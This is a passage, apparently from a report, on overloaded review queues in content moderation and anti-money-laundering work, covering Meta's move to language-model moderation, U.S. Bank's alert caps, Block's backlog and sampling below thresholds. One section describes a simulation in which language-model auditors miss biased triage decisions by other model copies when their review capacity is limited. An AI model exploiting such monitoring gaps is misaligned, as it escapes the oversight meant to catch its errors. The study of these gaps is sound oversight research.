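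The episode is at best a rough experiment, because people also posted different things during lockdowns and YouTube's removals had varied before, with about 9 million in the second quarter of 2019. The software was also much weaker than the language models of 2026. Still, the two companies' results show that automation can cause different kinds of error. It removed more harmless videos when its settings were strict, and it found fewer violations where it depended on people's labels.

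### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automated search for violations to illegal and severe content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that this had halved enforcement mistakes in the US while the share of views going to violating content stayed largely the same for most problem areas. This improvement came before the company's large shift to language models, so anyone comparing later results with those from 2024 may wrongly credit the models for it.

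Meta (2026) announced on 19 March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. These vendors employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of the vendors and reported that the new tools used large language models.

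According to Meta, the AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams, among other work. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

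In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to compare each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to put AI first only once it had consistently beaten existing methods in all tests.

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that the change was well under way. According to the summary in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and by the end of the year they would handle nine in ten, but only for certain types of content. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) dates the press coverage to 25 June.

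The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, and that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Changing the model can change decisions even under the same policy, so earlier test results may not apply. An insider complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the fast rollout had too little oversight. According to the report, the shift would save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

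On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from anonymous Meta employees. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their description of "skeleton teams" and of colleagues who tried to contact a team and found that it no longer existed. Some teams had shrunk by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Staff said the systems often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users now found it much harder to reach a person who could reverse a mistake.

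Meta replied that in its latest tests, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users could appeal, and called claims of political bias baseless. heise and The Decoder had quoted the same two percentages in June, so either the later tests gave identical results or Meta was still citing figures at least five months old.

Outside evidence that wrongful removals have increased is suggestive but weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025, while other reports attribute all 657 to Meta. Even 514 in six months is nearly five times the 2025 rate. But more people may have learned that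 they could report to the group, and a logged case doesn't prove that the decision was wrong or that AI made it. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, 98 have a documented reply, and it isn't known whether a person wrote those replies.

### What the 13% figure leaves out

The practical effect of a 13% reduction in mistakes depends on the starting rate, which Meta hasn't given. If reviewers were wrong about 10 of every 100 posts they took down, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7. Meta also hasn't said whether "mistakes" includes violations that the system let through.

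Meta's claim and its employees' complaint can both be true, because the average error rate can fall while the rate for some languages rises. Suppose reviewers make 900,000 decisions about English posts and 100,000 about posts in other languages, and get 10% of each wrong, for a total of 100,000 mistakes. If an AI system makes 67,000 mistakes on the English posts and 20,000 on the others, its total of 87,000 is 13% lower, but its error rate outside English is 20%, double that of the reviewers.

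The number of decisions also matters. If the system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but over 15% more decisions than people did, it makes more mistakes in total. It can also repeat a mistake quickly. Meta acknowledged that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a very brief period in late 2025.

Meta has not published how many posts it used in the test behind the 13% figure, how it chose them, which languages they were in, who decided the right answers, or whether the human reviewers were its most experienced staff or a cross-section. It has explained some of its other measurements better. To measure enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, it has people label a sample of decisions. It gives a 95% range for the result and says that two people may label the same item, with a third settling disagreements.

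The precision figures give Meta some support. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, as quoted by Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts them at about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. A general collapse in accuracy should have lowered these averages. The report also says that language models helped reduce nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. But the precision averages combine old and new systems and all languages, and they cover most enforcement actions, not all. They also end before the Guardian's accounts appeared.

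No outsider has verified the 13% and 10% figures, according to Infobae. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board that independently reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, responded soon after the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material, but urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also offered to assess the systems themselves. The Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, argued that users should learn whether a person or a machine removed their post. Without that information, users can't tell which system made the errors they report.

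### Why the remaining cases are harder

A language model usually handles the easy cases first, because it can decide those confidently. The cases left for people then take longer and produce more errors, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

Suppose 60 of every 100 cases in a queue are easy and 40 are hard. A reviewer spends one minute on each easy case and gets 2% of them wrong. She spends three and a half minutes on each hard case and gets 20% wrong. The model then takes over 50 of the easy cases.

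| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for reviewers | 100 | 50 |
| Reviewers' minutes | 200 | 150 |
| Minutes per case | 2 | 3 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 9.2% | 16.4% |

The model now handles half the cases, but those cases made up only a quarter of the reviewers' work. At the hypothetical platform, where forty reviewers decided 7,200 cases a day, the remaining 3,600 would need thirty reviewers. If managers cut the team to twenty because the number of cases has halved, the team can decide only 2,400 a day, leaving 1,200 hard cases unreviewed. If managers still expect 180 decisions a day from each reviewer, reviewers will have to rush the cases that need more time.

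The same change can make a worse decision-maker look better. Suppose the model gets 4% of its easy cases wrong, twice the reviewers' rate on those cases. The platform's figures now show an error rate of 4% for the model and 16.4% for people, even though total errors per 100 cases have risen from 9.2 to 10.2. In a fair comparison, the model and the reviewers judge the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers, and a separate panel of experts decides the correct answers. Reviewers also need their usual amount of time, because rushing them would make the model look better by comparison.

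There is little good evidence on how large the shift in difficulty is at real platforms. The consultancy PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* forecasts that the volume of front-line moderation will level off and then decline while the remaining work becomes more complex. PwC sells advice to companies making this change, so its forecast is weaker evidence than a published series of review times would be. Job losses are easier to document. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a university commentary, reports that more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya were left without work when Meta abruptly ended one contract in February 2026.

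Handing easy cases to a model also leaves fewer new human labels for training. Easy cases can become hard without anyone noticing, for example when a harmless emoji becomes a code for selling drugs. A platform therefore needs people to keep deciding some easy cases, including a random sample of those the model has closed.

### Closing money-laundering alerts

A bank can use an AI agent (a language model that can use other software) to review alerts from its monitoring software. For each alert, the agent collects the customer's file, recent payments, earlier alerts and any news about the people involved. It compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer's job or business, writes up its findings and recommends closing the alert or investigating further. The bank can have an investigator check every recommendation, check only the recommendations to close, or let the agent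 close alerts by itself.

Closing an alert automatically is riskier than removing a post in one respect, because mistakes are harder to discover. The author of a removed post knows about it and can appeal, and YouTube's successful appeals in 2020 showed that its error rate had risen. If an agent wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer, the launderer won't complain, and the bank may never learn of the mistake.

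Accuracy is a misleading measure for this work because most alerts are harmless. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 warrant a suspicious activity report. An agent closes 6,000 alerts, including 30 of those 500. This saves 3,000 hours at half an hour per alert, and 99.5% of the closures are correct. But the bank now fails to report 6% of the suspicious activity its monitoring found.

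A bank should therefore judge an agent by the share of reportable alerts it wrongly closes. The hours saved measure only what the bank gained in exchange for those mistakes. HSBC's results with an earlier kind of AI show why the two measures should be kept separate. The bank said that a scoring system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old method and reduced alerts by 60%. These are the bank's own figures for software that decides which alerts to raise, and they don't measure how often a language model would wrongly close one.

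The right decision is also harder to establish for a money-laundering alert than for a post. A bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was laundering money, so it usually has to treat an investigator's decision as correct. If the bank trains an agent on past closures and tests it on others, a high score shows only that the agent copies its investigators, including their habit of closing certain kinds of alert too quickly. Having two senior investigators independently decide a sample of alerts gives a better standard, but it takes more of the time the agent is meant to save.

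US rules allow such tests. In a 2018 joint statement, the federal banking regulators and FinCEN, the agency that receives suspicious activity reports, said that a pilot of new methods should not by itself lead to criticism, even if it failed. A bank can therefore run an agent alongside its investigators for several months, without showing them its recommendations, and count how many reportable alerts it would have closed.

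FinCEN and the regulators also said in October 2025 that banks aren't required to document a decision not to file a report. This saves investigators a lot of writing, but a bank that lets an agent close alerts still has good reason to record the evidence the agent saw, the version of the model and instructions it used, and the explanation it gave. If the bank later discovers that the agent misread payments from one type of business, it can use those records to find and reopen the affected alerts.

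## Which cases go unreviewed

When a review queue is overloaded, the same kinds of cases tend to go unread every day. This coverage gap does no damage if the cases are harmless, but the company often can't tell because nobody has looked at them. Gaps have five main causes, and more than one can apply to the same case.

| Cause | Documented example | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody flags the case | U.S. Bank's monitoring software ignored money transfers by people without an account | Crime victims, because the police get no report |
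| Other cases rank higher | No fact-checker reached a manipulated video about a former Philippine president | Viewers whom the video misleads |
| The company closes the case or reviews it too late | Meta took nearly three weeks to remove a video of a crowd threatening a prisoner in Haiti | The person under threat |
| Too few reviewers know the language or subject | Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to check for wrongful removals | People who write and read in that language |
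| Nobody re-examines a wrongful removal | An Indian newspaper's post about girls' schools stayed down for five weeks | The author and the readers |

### Cases that nobody flags

From May 2009 to July 2014, U.S. Bank let people without an account send money through Western Union at its branches, but its monitoring software didn't cover their transfers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers in 2012, worth $582 million, and non-customers made about half of them. Branch staff noticed some suspicious transfers and filled in referral forms, but the bank's investigators didn't look into these until June 2013. When the bank later checked six months of transfers, it filed 431 late reports of suspicious activity. More investigators could have dealt with the forms sooner, but they still would have received no alerts about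 non-customers' transfers.

A platform can also flag one part of a post and miss the rest. In one Oversight Board case, a user posted several images together. Meta's software flagged an image with two slurs but not another with one slur. The reviewer could see only the flagged image and removed it, leaving the others up. On appeal, a second reviewer agreed. Meta's policy experts looked at all the images only after the Board had chosen the case. Meta could have counted the post as reviewed, although the first reviewer had seen only one of at least four images.

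### Flagged posts that rank too low

In March 2025, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's transfer to the International Criminal Court, manipulated videos about him spread on Facebook in the Philippines. Meta put one of these videos in the queue for its outside fact-checkers and temporarily showed it to fewer people outside the US. The fact-checkers rated several similar videos false, but the Oversight Board found that they never reviewed this one because the queue held too many posts.

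A user also reported the post. Rappler (2025), a Philippine news organisation that checks facts for Meta, told the Board that Meta didn't review the report because of its guidelines for prioritising reviews. A person reviewed the case only after the user appealed, and left the post up.

In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed that a post with a manipulated video could stay up, but said Meta should have labeled it and moved it up the fact-checking queue. The Board also found the video nearly identical to others that fact-checkers had already rated, so better matching could have settled the case without taking more of their time.

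The Board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble fact-checked ones without being near-copies. Meta classed this as work it already does. A separate queue would let a fact-checker deal with a group of similar videos at once, but someone would still have to work through the queue.

### Closed reports and late reviews

Software closes some reports before anyone reviews them. When a user reported an altered video of President Biden as hate speech, Meta automatically closed the report without a review, according to Atlanta Black Star. The user appealed, and a reviewer found no violation. In February 2024, the Oversight Board also concluded that the video didn't break Meta's rule on manipulated media. Closing the report therefore probably did little harm, but Meta couldn't have known that at the time. A report closed this way doesn't get reviewed unless the user appeals.

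A very late review can have much the same effect as none. Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video* (2023) describes footage of a crowd around a locked cell that held a suspected gang member. One person shouts that they are going to break the lock, and another that the people inside are already dead. The video broke Meta's rule against inciting violence, but the company took nearly three weeks to remove it.

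By then, the delay had changed which decision was right. In December 2023, a majority of the Oversight Board held that the danger had faded enough for Meta to leave the video up as newsworthy. Moderation had failed to protect the prisoner while the threat was fresh, then cut off public access to the footage afterwards. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Haitian police station video* (2024) notes that the Board also criticised how slowly Meta responded to reports.

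Extra checks can cause delays too. Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts a further review before removal to avoid mistakes. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reported that the Oversight Board found a constant backlog in the programme in 2022. Decisions about posts by users on the cross-check lists took more than five days on average. The posts stayed up in the meantime, so the programme protected prominent authors while leaving other people exposed to any harmful posts.

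### Too few reviewers for a language

A removed post in Meta's queue for wrongful removals stays down by default while it waits for review. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a post that waited there without anyone reviewing it.

On 20 January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that the Taliban had announced the reopening of schools for girls and women. A reader clicked to report the post but didn't finish the form. The click still triggered a model, which classified the post as a likely violation and sent it to a reviewer. The reviewer removed it the same day for praising a terrorist organisation. Meta also restricted the account of the person who posted it. The newspaper appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake, although Meta's rules allow reporting on such organisations.

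Software then placed the post in Meta's High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) queue, which the company uses to find its own wrongful removals. HIPO ranked posts by topic sensitivity, probability of a mistake, predicted views and the author's identity. Reviewers took cases only as their time allowed, and nobody reviewed this one "due to the capacity allocated to the market", in Meta's words, and because other posts ranked higher. Meta restored the post on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, and only because the Board had selected the newspaper's appeal.

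The newspaper claims more than a million readers a day, but only about 300 people had viewed the post, which probably lowered its priority. The Board thought the post should still have ranked high enough for review because its author was a news outlet. The Board asked Meta to improve the ranking and to add HIPO reviewers in all languages.

Meta said that fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on HIPO in mid-2022, and that they also worked on other queues. That was several months after the post had been restored, so the figure doesn't show how many were available while the post was waiting. More staff would have helped only partly, because two Urdu speakers had already misjudged the post, which the Board blamed on unclear instructions. Moderators didn't have to record their reasons, so Meta couldn't explain either mistake.

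The Digital Services Act makes some of these gaps easier to see by requiring very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. An EU-wide total, such as TikTok's 3,738 moderators, can hide a severe shortage in one language. Suppose a platform flags 2,000 posts a day in Polish and 1,000 in Portuguese, and has twenty reviewers for Polish and two for Portuguese. If each reviewer can decide 180 cases a day, together they can decide 3,960, more than the 3,000 flagged. But the Portuguese reviewers can decide only 360, so 640 Portuguese posts go unreviewed every day while the Polish reviewers have spare time.

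Even when reviewer counts are broken down by language, they don't reveal a gap unless the platform also publishes how many cases arrive in each language. A reviewer who reads two languages may be counted under both, and the reporting duty doesn't cover languages such as Urdu or Arabic, which many people in the EU use.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

Besides processing transfers without monitoring them, U.S. Bank limited how many alerts its software could raise, and kept the limits after its own tests had shown what they caused it to miss. The Justice Department and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describe how the limits worked.

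From 2004, the bank used monitoring software called Searchspace, which raised alerts in two ways. A tool called Security Blanket scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. Each month, it added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on the highest totals. The second tool ran 22 rules, called Queries, to detect signs of suspicious activity.

On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts a month instead of one for every account above a chosen level of risk. The monthly number fell from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. The bank also capped the six Queries that usually raised the most alerts. Another rule blocked new Query alerts on any account that had already had one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report. In 2013, this rule alone suppressed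 about 6,000 to 7,000 alerts worth pursuing, according to estimates based on just three Queries.

The caps matched the number of alerts the team could handle. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still had only about that many in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. An employee noted that the number of Query alerts the team handled was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009, the officer in charge of the money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the bank would have to review more alerts.

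From 2007, investigators also examined samples of activity that fell just below the limits on Queries. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of what they had tested in the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%. If the bank had set the limits well, most of this activity should have been harmless. Some employees wanted to lower the limits. The bank ended the tests in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because they kept exposing a problem it wasn't fixing.

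The OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, had warned U.S. Bank several times against limiting its monitoring to what its staff could handle. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing the caps on alerts and said the OCC knew about the practice. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps as a risk, and the chief compliance officer deleted those references. The bank didn't begin to fix the problem until June 2014, when questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

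### What the bank had missed

The OCC then ordered the bank to review old transactions. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. The others concerned Western Union transfers, high-risk customers and cash services. Each part of the look-back covered only about six months, but the bank had kept the caps for at least five years, so it probably missed many more suspicious transactions.

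A consultant also sampled accounts that had fallen below the limits. Of 68 accounts from Queries, 26 (38%) showed unusual activity for which the consultant found no reasonable explanation. For Security Blanket, 21 of 97 accounts (about 22%) did. These samples are small, and not every unexplained account would have led to a report. The yield was lower over the whole look-back, in which the bank filed about one report for every 11 new alerts.

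The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket cap at 1,000 alerts a month instead of lowering it to 500. With 500 extra alerts a month, the bank would have filed about one more report for every 29 extra alerts. If each alert took two hours and an investigator had 150 productive hours a month, the bank would have needed about seven more investigators to review them.

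In February 2018, FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million and the OCC imposed one of $75 million. The parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a case as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. These sums overlap because FinCEN agreed to treat its penalty as paid if the bank paid the Treasury $70 million and U.S. Bancorp paid what it owed under the agreement. The penalties also covered conduct other than the caps, including about 5,000 reports of cash transactions that named the wrong beneficiary.

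U.S. Bancorp admitted willfully failing to maintain an effective programme. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received memos about the overstretched staff. FinCEN said his actions had prevented the filing of "many, many" reports.

### Block's backlog

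At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, the backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order*, signed in April 2025. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which added to the backlog by raising more alerts.

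Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days after an alert to recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to open an investigation and 129 days to file a report. Alerts seem to have spent more than half of that time waiting for someone to start on them. Block filed some reports more than a year after the alert.

A fairly small daily shortage of analysts can create such a backlog. If Block's backlog grew by 151,000 alerts over two years, about 207 more alerts arrived each day than analysts could decide. At half an hour per alert and six productive hours a day per analyst, 17 more analysts on duty every day could have kept up. Clearing the 169,000 alerts already waiting would have taken another 84,500 hours.

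In the meantime, suspicious activity could continue on the service, and the police had to wait for reports about it. According to Claims Journal's *Jack Dorsey's Block to Pay New York $40 Million* (2025), Block agreed to pay $40 million and hire an independent monitor for a year, but did not admit the findings. The penalty also covered weak checks on customers' identities and bitcoin transfers, among other things.

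Other regulators had acted three months earlier. 48 state regulators imposed an $80 million penalty on Block for failures in its controls against money laundering, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* (2025). Block also agreed to pay $55 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, and up to $120 million in compensation to users, according to Payments Dive. American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering lapses* reports that the bureau had found Cash App users couldn't reach a live customer service agent, which kept Block from dealing with fraud.

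### Ranking by risk and capping by headcount

Supervisors want banks to spend most of their effort on the highest risks, so they accept that some activity gets no review. But FinCEN objected that U.S. Bank had set the number of alerts "without regard for the legitimate alerts that would be lost".

When a bank caps the number of accounts it reviews, growth can raise the score needed for an alert without anyone deciding that the accounts below it are safe to ignore. Suppose a bank reviews the 500 accounts with the highest risk scores, and the lowest of them scores 72. A threshold of 72 would select the same accounts. If the bank grows until 1,000 accounts score 72 or more, the threshold would produce 1,000 alerts, and managers would see from the growing backlog that the team is too small. The cap would still produce 500 alerts and no backlog, but accounts scoring between 72 and perhaps 80 would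 now go unreviewed.

A manager can defeat this safeguard by choosing whichever threshold produces 500 alerts. The bank therefore also needs to know what lies below its threshold and how much work it would take to find it. The next table uses invented figures for a bank whose investigators spend two hours on each alert.

| Score | Alerts a month | Alerts that deserve a report | Hours of work | Hours per report |
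|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 80–89 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 70–79 | 2,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 60–69 | 5,000 | 25 | 10,000 | 400 |

With time to review only 500 alerts, the bank stops at a score of 90 and misses 375 reports. That cutoff is hard to defend because the next 250 reports would take only eight hours each. At 150 productive hours a month per person, the bank would need 13 or 14 more investigators to find them. Lowering the cutoff to 60 would take another 93 investigators and find 125 more reports. Every bank has to stop somewhere, and stopping before those last 125 reports is much easier to defend.

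The distinction therefore holds even when staff are limited, but it depends on evidence about what the bank is missing. U.S. Bank was an easy case because about half of the activity it tested below its limits deserved a report. FinCEN didn't specify in its assessment what share would have been low enough. A bank that finds suspicious activity in 5% of such tests is a harder case. It may have good reasons to spend its money elsewhere, but it knows it is missing activity that the law requires it to report.

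Sudden growth makes the distinction harder to apply, since a bank can't train 14 investigators in a week. In the meantime it can either cap its alerts, as U.S. Bank did, or admit them all and build a backlog, as Block did. But both shortages lasted for years. A bank that raises its threshold for a few months, records why, keeps testing below it and hires more people would have a far stronger defence, though neither case establishes that a supervisor would accept it. New York's regulator said that compliance functions "must keep pace with company growth", according to PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App's Anti-Money Laundering Failures*.

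This argument applies less to payment fraud, because an analyst hired next month can't review a transfer that settles in half an hour. Platforms have more freedom than banks because no general duty requires them to find every violation. But under Ofcom's codes on staffing, a platform in the UK can't simply treat its current headcount as fixed.

### What an overloaded auditor misses

When reviewers run short of time, they may judge cases less carefully or leave more of them unopened. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, separated these two effects in a simulated disaster hospital, where language models decided which patients got a bed and other copies of the model audited the decisions. Each patient was paired with another who had the same medical condition but differed in one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality or religion. Arslan counted the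 outcome as biased if the two received different treatment.

The share of biased outcomes that auditors catch is

share caught = coverage × share caught among reviewed cases

With unlimited time, the auditors reviewed every case and caught 81.6% of the biased outcomes. When they could make only one review per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the cases and caught 56.2% of the biased outcomes. Their judgement was no worse on the cases they did review, where they caught 85.7% of the biased outcomes, so the drop came from the cases they never opened.

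Arslan then kept the same limit but had the auditors start with decisions that denied a patient care or mentioned a protected attribute in the explanation, instead of taking cases as they arrived. Coverage rose to 91.7%. The share of biased outcomes caught rose to 79.2%, but that increase could be due to chance.

The percentages appear to come from very few cases. They are consistent with 32 biased pairs under the original order, of which auditors reviewed 21 and caught 18, and only 24 pairs under the new order. The ranking was based on signs of the exact mistake that the experiment measured, an advantage that real queues often lack. The study used a single model, GPT-4o mini, and has not been peer reviewed. The steady judgement may not carry over to people who work under pressure, because software doesn't get tired.

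Distinguishing coverage from judgement is still useful for anyone who runs a queue. In a quality check of reviewed cases alone, the overloaded auditors would have scored slightly better than those with unlimited time, even though they missed more than twice the share of biased outcomes.

### Small, slow and scattered abuse

Ranking by risk leaves gaps even when a company has chosen its threshold carefully, because most rankings are based on each case's risk alone. A criminal can avoid review by keeping each payment small, even if the model gives the payments high fraud scores. Suppose a bank reviews payments with an expected loss above €100, and a criminal makes 10,000 payments of €150, each with a fraud score of 0.50. The expected loss is €75 per payment, so analysts review none of them, although the total expected loss is €750,000.

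In one such case, Cash App's owner, Block, filed a single report on 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and had made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. The average transaction was about $82, and the average account had moved about $95. Cash App set a limit of $1,000 in 30 days for accounts that hadn't passed full identity checks and shared a linked card or bank account. Users could get around the limit by opening more Cash App accounts and linking different cards or bank accounts.

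An $82 transaction would rank near the bottom of almost any queue sorted by amount, even though the activity it belongs to averages about $17,600 per person and totals $1.6 million. Grouping linked accounts can move such scattered abuse to the top of the queue, but only after the company has found the links. In another case, about 25 to 30 people opened 8,359 Cash App accounts before Block noticed, using false details and automatically generated email addresses and phone numbers.

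Slow-spreading posts can also go unreviewed if the platform ranks by recent views. A post that gets 20 views an hour for 60 days reaches 28,800 views, but a steady supply of new viral posts can keep it below the cut-off the whole time. Ranking by predicted remaining views helps only if the platform recognises early that the post will keep its small audience for two months.

Ranking by size also favours people with more money or a larger audience. An €80 fraud may take a customer's food money for the week, but a queue sorted by amount puts it far below a €5,000 loss that a richer customer can absorb. A post in a language with few speakers will rarely have a large predicted audience, so it can rank low, and the queue may also have few reviewers for that language.

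A company can reserve some reviews for cases that would otherwise rank too low, for example by setting a minimum number of reviews for each language or for payments under €100. It can estimate how much less harm its reviews will then prevent. Suppose the invented platform moves 200 of its 4,200 discretionary reviews to posts in small languages. If each review it gives up would have prevented 1.8 points of harm and each new one prevents 1.2, the platform prevents 120 fewer points a day by its own measure. The actual difference may be smaller, because the platform has reviewed few posts in those languages and its estimates of their harm are therefore weak.

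## Measuring what the queue misses

Most of a company's statistics describe the cases its reviewers open, and it knows least about the ones they never open. Makhijani and colleagues list two counts that Facebook used: jobs closed (cases that reviewers decided) and jobs actioned (cases in which reviewers took content down). The queue's hit rate is the share of decided cases that lead to action.

A high hit rate can mean that the model ranks cases well or that the cutoff is too high. The invented bank investigates only alerts scoring 90 or more and files reports on 40% of them. If it lowered the cutoff to 80, its hit rate would fall to 30%, but it would file 450 reports a month instead of 200. Another bank might also file reports on 40% of the alerts it investigates but have only ten reportable cases below its cutoff, compared with 375 at the first bank. Nobody can tell the two banks apart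 without reviewing alerts below the cutoff, as U.S. Bank's staff did until the bank ended their tests.

### Missing labels and what a model learns from them

A company's own decisions determine which outcomes it learns, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues named "selective labels" in 2017. Card customers report many of the frauds that a bank lets through, so the bank mostly lacks outcomes for the payments it refused. A platform, by contrast, lacks outcomes for posts it left up, unless a user complains.

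Banks seldom learn whether the customers they report were laundering money. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank may not find out until criminals have changed their methods. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes the same problem at an insurer. Its staff labeled claims as laundering after limited investigations, without telling the customers, and public court records show no prosecution for money laundering in the reported cases. A model caught more laundering within the investigators' budget when it trained on every claim they had investigated, rather than only those they had judged to be laundering. The larger set gave the model more examples, but it may also have taught the model which claims investigators tend to open.

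Missing labels can also distort comparisons between models. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive variants receive one about half as often as standard ones. A test that treats unconfirmed payments as legitimate therefore counts many correct alerts as false alarms. This error is most common for the models that are best at catching evasive criminals.

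The damage grows when a company retrains its model on labels that count unreviewed posts as harmless. Suppose 500 posts advertise a new scam and the model scores all of them too low for review. Users report ten, and reviewers confirm that those ten break the rules. If the company labels the other 490 as harmless, the retrained model learns that only 2% of such posts are violations. It then gives the scam low scores again, so reviewers see no more of it than before.

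### Sampling below the threshold

A company can estimate what it missed by reviewing a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

1. Define the population. For the invented platform, this is the 1,980,000 items a day that its software doesn't flag. For simplicity, assume that the software leaves all of them up. Flagged posts that expire unreviewed need a separate sample, and so do automatic removals.
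2. Select items at random, giving each a known chance of selection above zero. The chance can be the same for every item or differ between strata, which are groups based on score, views, language or amount.
3. Have reviewers decide the items without seeing the model's score, because of automation bias.
4. Weight each violation by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the platform selected one item in 1,000, each violation in the sample stands for 1,000 in the population.
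5. Calculate an interval around the result.

The fourth step amounts to

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if sampled item i is a violation and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is its chance of selection.

Suppose the platform uses 360 of its 7,200 daily reviews, or 5%, on a simple random sample, and reviewers find no violations. The 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is the rate p at which a sample of n items would contain no violations only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives roughly p = 3/n. With 360 items, the bound is 0.83%, so the platform could still be missing up to about 16,500 violations a day.

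The estimate is still imprecise when reviewers find a few violations. If they found two, the estimate would be 11,000 misses a day, with a 95% interval from about 1,300 to 39,000. Pooling samples over a longer period makes the estimate more precise. If reviewers found nothing in 10,800 items over 30 days, the upper bound would fall to 0.028%, or 550 misses a day. But a monthly average can hide a burst of abuse that lasted two days.

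### Taking more of the sample from risky strata

The platform can get more from the same 10,800 reviews by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. The next table uses invented results for one month.

| Score | Items a day | Reviewed in the month | Violations found | Items each review stands for | Estimated misses a day | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 up to the threshold | 20,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 333 | 2,000 | 1,700–2,300 |
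| 0.005–0.05 | 160,000 | 4,200 | 42 | 1,143 | 1,600 | 1,150–2,150 |
| Below 0.005 | 1,800,000 | 4,800 | 0 | 11,250 | 0 | 0–1,125 |

The weighted estimate is 3,600 misses a day. Without the weights, the platform would have divided 222 violations by 10,800 reviews and concluded that it missed about 40,700 a day, because it sampled so many items from the riskiest group.

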